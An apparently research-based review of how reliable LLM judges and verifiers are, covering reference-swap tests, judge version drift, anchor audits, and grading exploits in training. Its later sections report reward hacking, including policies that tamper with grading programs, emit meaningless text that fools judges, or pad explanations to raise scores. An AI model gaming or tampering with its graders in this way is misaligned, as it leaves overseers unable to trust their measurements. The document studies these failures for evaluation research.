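| Original | Original | Correct | 96.3% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Original | Replacement | Incorrect | 97.6% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Replacement | Original | Incorrect | 85.5% | 23.1% | 91.8% |
| Replacement | Replacement | Correct | 14.0% | 47.1% | 98.8% |

The accuracy gap is the average of the top two rows minus the average of the bottom two. Lee and colleagues report that GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, a gap of 48.7 points. (The top two rows average 97.0%, so one of their figures must be slightly off.) GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%.

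In the bottom half of the table, GPT-4o came close to rejecting every answer, which would score 50%. It rejected the false answer even though that answer matched the reference, and it usually rejected the true answer because that one didn't match. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B, by contrast, accepted the true answer 77% of the time, even though it didn't match the reference.

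The accuracy gap doesn't show this difference, which matters when an answer key is out of date. If the stored answer is "China" and a model answers "India", a judge like Qwen 2.5 72B may well accept "India", while one like GPT-4o will probably reject it, even though GPT-4o ignores references far more often than a judge that followed its instructions would.

Random swaps also exaggerate the problem because they create errors that no real answer key would contain, such as naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. GPT-4o's average gap across the four datasets was about 14 points with plausible swaps, compared with 36 with random ones.

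### Does a more capable judge obey better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem, and they call it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their own results support only part of that. These are the average gaps over the four datasets with random swaps:

| Judges | Average gap in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B | 31, 27 |
| Qwen 2.5: 7B, 32B, 72B | 26, 29, 26 |
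| Qwen 3 without reasoning: 4B, 30B | 26, 30 |
| Qwen 3 with reasoning: 4B, 30B | 17, 7 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 36, 27, 2 |

Size made no consistent difference among models that answer directly. But the three judges trained to reason before answering, the two Qwen 3 reasoning models and GPT-5, had smaller gaps than all the others. The cleanest comparison is between the two 30B Qwen models, which are from the same family. On SciQ, the plain version fell from 98.6% to 49.3% and the reasoning version from 99.0% to 85.2%. Among the reasoning models, larger ones had smaller gaps. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, so we can't tell from its result which change mattered, but its gap of 2 points is hard to explain if the limitation is fundamental.

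Asking an older model to reason does not have the same effect. Prompting GPT-4o to explain its verdict before giving it increased its gap on SciQ from 49 points to 66 with random swaps. In the Mowgli example, the judge noted in its explanation that the reference was incorrect, then failed the answer that matched it. With plausible swaps, the same prompt reduced the gap. Explicitly telling the judge not to use outside knowledge worked better on random swaps but still left a 34-point gap on SciQ.

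### GPT-5.2 and other recent models

One study seems to contradict the good result for GPT-5. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training and told them to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it matched what the model had learned, the largest drop of the six models tested.

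The task was harder than judging, however. GPT-5.2 had to read a passage, work out what it implied and choose among four answers, whereas a judge with a short reference only has to compare two statements. When Sun and colleagues asked models just to copy the relevant sentence from a passage, the contradictions made little difference. Judging against a reference probably falls somewhere between copying and answering.

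Sun and colleagues suspect that stronger models may be more biased judges, but they tested only one judge, GPT-4o, on 50 examples. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. If chance agreement was about 50%, the difference is roughly three examples. In one of them, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the stored answer was "Yes". The response also said yes, but it repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o failed the response as dangerous, which went against its instructions but would be sensible in almost any other setting.

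In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) later used GPT-5.2 and four other recent models to mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The judges marked each answer without a solution to refer to, with the correct solution, and with a false one, which might have a flipped sign or be ten times too large. The error is the average difference between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

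| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every judge did worse with a false solution than with none. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models follow the reference instead of checking the physics. Lee and colleagues found the opposite fault in GPT-4o, and one would also expect the opposite if GPT-5.2 relied on its own knowledge over the reference.

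The judges deferred only partly to the false solutions. When given one, they withheld between 29% and 60% of the marks on the 652 answers that deserved full marks. A judge that followed the false solution exactly would have withheld nearly all of them, apart from any credit for method. The prompt may have encouraged this partial deference, since its instructions required strict comparison with the solution but also allowed credit for a correct alternative method. The judges gave their marks without first writing out their reasoning, so the study doesn't show how the same models behave when they do.

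A newer reasoning judge also tends to follow an incomplete reference. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to grade short factual answers. Their annotators found 26 factually correct answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers an average score of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that also saw facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

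### When disobedience is useful

The main swapped-reference tests used only false replacement references, so a judge that rejected one broke its instructions but was factually right. Auditors keep finding wrong answers in the keys of real benchmarks, so the same behaviour could correct some scores there. It introduces errors when the key is right and the judge is wrong.

The evidence so far suggests that judges seldom overrule a correct key. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 came from questions it had answered wrongly, so it must usually have accepted the human reference over its own answer. Lee and colleagues found further support in a test on questions where a judge's own answer differed from the stored one. When they used the judge's answer as the replacement reference, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. They took this as proof that judges work reliably when the reference agrees with their knowledge,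 but the judges followed the original reference just as well, even though it contradicted their own answers. Perhaps they held their mistaken beliefs only weakly, or recognised the right answer when they saw it.

This would also explain two other results. Judges were less likely to follow a false reference when it was a famous name than when it was an obscure one, and less likely when the fact never changes than when it changes quickly. They seem to overrule a reference mainly when they are confident. Unfortunately, answer keys go out of date soonest on facts that change quickly, where judges are most likely to follow the stored answer.

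Overruling even a small share of correct reference answers can cancel the benefit of overruling wrong ones, because most reference answers are correct. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a judge overrules 60% of those, which corrects its verdict on 3% of the questions. If it also overrules just over 3% of the correct reference answers, it introduces as many errors as it removes.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a judge was wrong to overrule the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the dataset took it to be about the cast of the 2003 film. The model being tested answered that the two characters have no names, and made clear how it had read the question. The judge ignored the reference and passed the answer. The paper counts this as an error but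 acknowledges that the answer is hard to fault.

Whether the judge followed the reference can't be determined from the final score alone. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 of its reference answers are wrong. A model answers 900 questions correctly, including 45 of those 50.

| Judge | What it does | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Follows every stored answer | 85.5% |
| B | Overrules the key on the 45 correct answers it would reject | 90.0% |
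| C | Follows the 50 wrong stored answers, but passes 45 wrong answers elsewhere | 90.0% |

B and C both report the correct score, but C made 90 errors in reaching it. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key wouldn't distinguish them either, because both differ from the key 45 times, so someone has to look at the answers being graded.

In Feng and colleagues' results, a judge that saw only the references wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. This suggests that when a judge follows the reference, checking the rejected answers would uncover most of the errors. A judge that overrides the reference also makes mistakes among the answers it passes, so those need checking too.

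## How far do scores move when the judge is replaced?

Replacing an LLM judge can change scores a lot even when the outputs stay the same. In one audit of essay graders, switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000. In another comparison, the average hardly changed, but more than a third of the individual verdicts were different.

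Judge drift is a change in scores caused by the judge rather than the outputs. To recognise it, an evaluator first needs to know how much scores vary when the judge stays the same.

### Rerunning the same judge

Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The judge was a fixed, dated version with its randomness setting at zero. Three identical runs on the same day gave one of the models scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Yet between two runs, the verdict changed between win, tie and loss on an average of 21.2% of the prompts.

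Most of these changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. A rerun changed the verdict on about 43% of the prompts that had been exactly tied and about 5% of those with a clear winner. The small change in the total was still enough to move the model from 11th to 7th and back to 11th on a leaderboard of 28.

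Setting a hosted model's randomness to zero doesn't make its output repeatable, because the provider processes many users' requests together and the mix slightly affects the calculation. Small judges that rate one answer at a time can be even noisier. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small GPT models rated answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated ratings of the same answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that the noise from repeated judging was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, and recommends reading its rankings as broad tiers.

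Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and kept the instructions the same. The total moved by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, twice as many as when GPT-4.1 judged the prompts again three months later. Either judge would have led to the same conclusion about how the two models compare, but training labels taken from the verdicts would have differed for more than a third of the prompts.

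### Changes behind one model name

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers use hosted models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers looked for sudden shifts far outside the usual range.

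They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but providers can still alter or run differently. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a judge in use for six months would have about a 35% chance of changing at least once. Its scores wouldn't necessarily move, because the test can detect a single step of further training and can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Nobody checked whether any of the 37 changes affected a judge's verdicts.

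The test is most useful as a cheap warning that a model has changed. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints on a large model marketplace returned. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It finds prompts whose outputs change noticeably after tiny changes to the model, then sends those prompts repeatedly to check for changes.

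### Three new versions and one set of proposals

Open replacement is easier to study because researchers can run both versions of the judge on the same outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) did this with 348 research proposals based on machine learning conference submissions, to test a common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They used open-weight models so that no provider could alter a judge during the study, and they set their analysis plan before each stage of scoring.

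The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals. The rank correlations are Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank correlation between old and new version | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation when old version scores twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
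| Rank correlation when new version scores twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Two of the three new judges were more lenient, and the shift in scores with Gemma was too small to distinguish from zero. The assumption therefore fails, though three replacements are too few to show which direction is more common.

The average is not very informative for Mistral, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. With so many ties, the tie-breaking rule largely decides which proposals make the top 30%. Choosing 30% at random twice would change about 70% of the selection, so a 59% change is not far from chance. The old Mistral also changed 38% of its own selection when it scored the pool again. A follow-up analysis estimated that replacing Mistral changed 14 percentage points more of the selection than a rerun would have, compared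 with 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. By that measure, replacing Gemma changed the selection most, even though its average moved least.

### Why recalibration repairs only one kind of change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal as

s = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments on criteria such as evidence and novelty, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change causes a different problem. In an invented example, the old judge gives evidence and novelty equal weight.

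| Proposal | Evidence | Novelty | Old score | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

If the origin moves, every score rises by one point. Adding one point to the old scores makes them comparable with the new ones.

In the "changed order" column, the new judge gives evidence three quarters of the weight. A and B used to tie at 6 and now score 7 and 5, and C has overtaken B. A correction based only on the old scores would give A and B the same new score, so somebody has to score the proposals again.

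When resolution is lost, every proposal gets a 7, and no correction can recover the differences between proposals. A correction can still look excellent. The best one for Mistral predicted the new scores with an average error of 0.06 points, because nearly all of those scores were the same.

Qwen's scores mainly shifted by a roughly constant amount between versions, while Gemma's ranking of the proposals changed. Gemma's new version was stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated weakest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest. A stretched scale could produce that pattern without changing the ranking, and recalibration can correct it. The better evidence for a changed ranking is that the old and new versions agreed with each other much less than either agreed with itself.

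A new judge can change the order for the better. The new Gemma's scores correlated with the reviewers' ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A team that switched to it would get better scores but couldn't compare them with last year's.

Mistral's loss of resolution in its scores depended on the task and the wording of the instructions. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the defects it listed distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Paraphrasing the instructions restored part of the spread in scores. On 48 pieces of code, the same model used its scale normally.

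Zhang and Yang also tested whether differences in knowledge explained the disagreement between the two versions. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by 0.06 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. General facts about the research field, added as a placebo, moved the scores at least as much. But the lists covered only about 5% of the faults reviewers had identified, so facts chosen by an expert might narrow the gap more.

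### An audit before the switch

An anchor set is a frozen set of outputs with trusted scores, which a team re-grades to check a grader. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on such a set, with some proposals known to be sound and others known to be flawed. It asks three questions in this order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half the anchors the same score, or barely separate sound ones from flawed ones? If so, don't use it.
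2. Do the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself? If so, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. Do they disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors? If so, recalibrate.

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so they tested the thresholds on two new pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and DeepSeek's larger v4 model was more lenient than its smaller one by 0.42. For both pairs, the audit recommended recalibration.

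That advice is doubtful for the GPT pair. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other slightly less than each agreed with itself, so by the second question, the team should rescore. The same is true of Qwen. Recalibration helped on a larger pool of 220 proposals, where it cut the GPT versions' disagreements over acceptance from 33% to 19%. But many disagreements remained, and recalibration that preserves order can't change which proposals rank highest.

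The anchor estimates were also wrong about the size of some shifts. The estimate for the GPT pair was 0.45, compared with 0.73 in the larger pool, and the estimate for Gemma was 0.30, compared with 0.11. An audit of this size can detect a change, but a team that needs to know how large the change is should use a random sample of its own outputs.

A newer or larger judge does not necessarily make fewer mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared each model with the next across four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax M2. Accuracy improved reliably only from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next, and only on two datasets. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points. Majority voting over repeated samples from one judge added little, because the judge tended to repeat its errors.

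### Twelve essay graders

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 LLM judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them on 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data and had each judge score every essay three times.

On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All 12 judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure differences in strictness, because subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged.

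The study included five changes of version:

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The judge's agreement with human scores, measured by a partial-credit kappa, clearly changed in four of the five cases. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version would become stricter or more lenient while its agreement stayed the same. Watching agreement would therefore have revealed most of the changes, but not whether the new judge was stricter, or by how much.

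These versions were openly released, so the name "silent drift" can mislead. To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 extra essays at three points during the study. This check detected one change, the provider's withdrawal of access to Claude Sonnet 4. Any request to that judge would have revealed the withdrawal, so it doesn't show how well 12 essays would detect a subtle change. Rescoring 20 essays under both the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the 19-point change needed about 100 essays.

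The shifts were large, but calibration reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Calibration meant subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores. Most of the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays initially had a passing human score but a failing score from Nova Lite. Calibration cut this share to 10%, but it raised the share with a failing human score and a passing Nova Lite score from 1% to 16%.

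### Did the product change, or the judge?

Companies also use LLM judges to monitor products after release. If the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by mixing human-scored anchors into the stream of new outputs. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

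It is hard to tell when a change in scores is more than noise. A common approach is to run a significance test on recent scores each time a new one arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as tests are repeated. In Li's simulations on one dataset, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's method is like betting repeatedly that the judge has changed, and it raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 times the starting sum. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 1%. The method runs ten of these tests at once, one for each direction of change on each of five scoring criteria, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

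A second monitor tracks the product's scores. The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of outputs after the product alarm. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The change was easy to attribute because the new judge was more lenient and the product monitor checked only for falling scores.

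A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and the product in the other 10. But the product had also got worse in half of the 120 runs. When both have changed, the method reports only the changed judge, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence about the product. A team therefore has to fix the judge and then check the product again, or it would miss a real fault.

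The anchors must also be rescored often enough. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the score change to the product in 98 of 120 runs with an artificially harsh judge.

### A literacy trial scored again

Replacing the judge can also change the results of research that doesn't test AI. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 US schools. Trained people had scored the pupils' argumentative writing, and the original study found an effect size of 0.44 for social studies essays. Yang and Wang had eight LLMs score the essays with the original rubric and repeated the analysis.

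The effect was positive and statistically significant with every LLM, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B. Severity alone can't explain the range, because a judge that takes 20 points off every essay doesn't change the difference between the two groups.

Random scoring errors are one likely cause, since they make a standardised effect look smaller. If an LLM's scores were the human scores plus unrelated noise, the estimate would be 0.44 multiplied by the correlation between the two sets of scores. That would be 0.32 for gpt-oss-120B, which had the highest correlation (0.73), and 0.29 for Gemma (0.65). But Gemma's actual estimate was the larger one. This could be chance, but a judge might also favour or penalise something that the programme taught pupils to do. A researcher can't detect that from the correlation with human scores and has to compare the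 judge's errors in the two groups.

### Do human graders drift?

People's standards change too. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, cite two studies from educational testing, by Congdon and McQueen (2000) and Myford and Wolfe (2009), for the finding that individual raters become stricter or more lenient over time. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which cites similar work, sets out the standard model for separating raters from what they rate:

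log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k, θ is the person's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from score k − 1 to k. Because the model gives each rater one constant λ, it can correct for a uniform shift in a rater's severity but not for a change in the rater's criteria.

A newer version, the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), allows a rater's severity to change as they work through the scripts. Severity can also depend on the previous script, so a rater may mark an average essay more harshly after reading an excellent one.

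A new human grader can distort a trend just as a new LLM judge can. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI system that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that people had scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second began scoring about half of each batch. The second reviewer was stricter by 0.79 standard deviations, enough to lower the average by about 0.4. As a result, the unadjusted scores looked flat even though the system had improved by an estimated 0.53 standard deviations.

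The researchers could make this adjustment because both reviewers had scored the same batches. But if both had gradually become more lenient, the scores would look as if the system had improved. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical problems, which makes a real improvement more likely. A more direct check would be to have the reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August.

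Drift in human graders is probably easier to contain, because different people are unlikely to change in the same way on the same day, while a new version of an LLM judge affects every score at once. But a team can keep an old open-weight judge and run it again years later, which it can't do with a person's standards.

### Does a fixed reference reduce drift or hide it?

A fixed source prevents judge drift when the grader has nothing to decide. An exact-match program gives the same verdict every year, so it keeps marking "India" wrong even if that has become the correct answer. The score is stable but no longer measures what it was meant to.

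A source that leaves the grader some discretion does less to keep scores stable when the judge is replaced. Sunkavalli's judges all used the same written rubric, and their scores still shifted by up to 133 points between judge versions. A reference answer probably helps more, since judges agree more often when they have one. But a new version may overrule the reference answer more or less often than the old one did. A direct test would have an old and a new judge score the same outputs, with and without reference answers, and compare how far the scores move.

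An anchor set can reveal a judge's drift, though not correct it, as long as the trusted scores are still right. Li notes that if the standard behind those scores changes, a gap between judge and anchors becomes weaker evidence that the judge is wrong. A new judge with more recent knowledge could be flagged because it is right, while an old judge that shares the anchors' outdated answers would never be flagged. Someone therefore has to review the anchors' scores from time to time, and rescore the old anchors alongside any new ones so that the two sets can be compared.

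## Which kind of grading is easier to exploit in training?

LLM judges are usually easier to exploit in training than fixed sources because they tend to accept bad outputs, and a policy can learn what makes them do so. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting good outputs. This slows learning, but they seldom reward wrong answers. However, policies have exploited programs that check only part of a task, and some judges have resisted exploitation. Even an accurate judge can be exploited if its rubric leaves out something important.

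Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier randomly passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Correct answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = 0.7, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the two error rates, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.55. Under GRPO, correct answers therefore score an average of 0.35 above that and wrong ones 0.35 below, instead of 0.5 above and below with a perfect verifier. The training signal is 70% as strong but still favors correct answers.

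*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out the effect over a whole training run, using an idealised model in which answers are simply right or wrong. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. As long as J is positive, p keeps falling, however noisy the verifier. If J is zero the policy learns nothing systematic, and if J is negative it learns to give wrong answers. Real training runs have a limited budget and often a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so random errors can also lower the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite losses of 0.2 to 31 points, depending partly on the model.

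Two verifiers with the same J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) aren't always equally good. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The likely reason is a difference in σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 20% of the policy's answers are correct. A verifier with 10% false positives and 60% false negatives passes 16% of all answers, so σ is about 0.37 and the signal, J divided by σ, is 0.82. With the two error rates swapped, the verifier passes 66%, σ is about 0.47, and the signal falls to 0.63. On problems that the policy mostly gets right, the verifier with more false positives would give the stronger signal.

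### Errors the policy can find

Systematic errors, which depend on something in the response, can do more harm than random ones because the policy may learn to trigger them. Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it passes every answer containing a certain phrase, which appears in 1% of the policy's wrong answers. J starts at 0.99, so this verifier looks much better than the one above. But training makes the phrase more common because every wrong answer that contains it is rewarded. If the policy ends up using the phrase every time, right and wrong answers receive the same reward and J falls to zero.

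*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested verifiers with planted errors of this kind on arithmetic tasks. With clean rewards, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also passed any answer containing one particular word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. With a different trigger, it stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much extra reward it brought.

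Systematic false negatives are less dangerous than false positives because they withhold rewards instead of giving them for bad work. They can still teach a policy odd workarounds. One policy started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

### Rules and models as verifiers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based and model-based verifiers, both on stored answers and in training. The rule-based verifiers were programs that compare a final answer with the stored one. More than 99% of the answers they passed were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. For example, a program may not recognise "180 minutes" as "3 hours". Such rejections were more common for stronger models and harder questions. On a set of general science questions, one program rejected more than half of the correct answers.

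A hybrid verifier recovers some of the correct answers that rules wrongly reject by sending only the rejected answers to a small language model. Huang and colleagues trained a 7B model with each kind of verifier. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 before training to 55.0 with rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took about 26% more training time.

They then fine-tuned a small model to be a better verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. When used to train a policy, however, it did worse than the original model. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to get the verifier to accept text with no mathematical content. The policy's best average before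 the collapse was 55.6, barely better than with rules alone.

The fine-tuned model was also part of a hybrid with rules, but this did not protect against exploitation. The hybrid uses the model to judge only the answers that the rules reject, and it passes any answer that either part accepts. It therefore passes every wrong answer that the model would accept.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers with 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answers. These often fooled verifiers that generate text, usually some reasoning, before the verdict, but almost never fooled xVerify, which outputs only a verdict. When they used a 3B version of xVerify in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Using a larger model helped less reliably than using a verdict-only design. Of two 72B models from the same family, the one specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0% of the misleading answers on average,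 and the other accepted 1.2%.

The model used in the successful hybrid also failed many of these tests, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find its weaknesses. If so, a verifier that has been safe with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

### Exploits of tests and exploits of judges

Models can exploit fixed tests that check a stand-in for the task. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the output produces the correct labels. Trained models often listed the labels without finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

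The worst results came when the policy could change the grading program. In one such experiment, 99.9% of the outputs ended up tampering with the program, and the policy solved only 1.2% of the problems.

A gap in the tests does little harm if the policy doesn't learn to exploit it. In another experiment, lenient tests for short Python programs raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems. The amount of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps, so these errors behaved much like random ones.

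Judges have a different weakness, which is that they mark some empty or generic text "correct" whatever the question. In one training run, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same meaningless opening phrase. Another experiment ran mathematics training ten times against the same kind of judge, and five runs collapsed. A single run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

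Gaps in tests are probably easier to close than weaknesses in judges. Repairing the 18 worst test suites in the Python experiment would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded code. For AI agents that use software tools, stricter grading programs cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate. Retraining a judge on the text that had fooled it also prevented collapses, but other text, found in a new search, still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

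### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

Most experiments on reward hacking estimate the true quality of outputs with a stronger judge, which may also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can compute the true score exactly.

The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case had ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program could find every smallest set of features that determined the decision. An explanation's true score combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) and recall (the share of needed features that were cited).

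The researchers trained a 4B model for 150 steps against each of seven flawed verifiers. The true score was 0.73 at the start. Training with the exact verifier raised it to 0.84 in one run and 0.91 in another.

| Verifier | True score after training | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision, ignores extra ones | 0.64–0.67 | Cites too many features |
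| Rewards recall only | 0.69 | Cites too many features |
| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.71 | Almost stops learning |
| Misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.82, 0.65–0.68, 0.64 | Learns less, or gets worse |
| Confuses similar features | 0.81–0.84 | Little or no harm |
| Works from rules with one rule missing | 0.84–0.88 | No clear harm |
| LLM judge reads the explanation | 0.87 | No clear harm |

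With the verifier in the top row, one explanation late in training cited eight features when three were enough. In one run, this verifier's average score on new cases was 0.94, while the true score was 0.67.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed for another reason. Nearly every response soon had the right decision, so all the responses in a group earned the same reward. Subtracting the group average left nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

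A verifier's scores can be far too high or too low without harming training, provided it ranks the responses correctly. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it usually still gave the better of two explanations the higher score.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher, and whether it scored explanations too high or too low overall. They conclude that verifiers that score too high are the more dangerous kind, because these did 2.3 times as much damage per ranking error that reached the policy. The table doesn't show this directly, since 15% or 30% noise lowered the true score about as much as the padding did.

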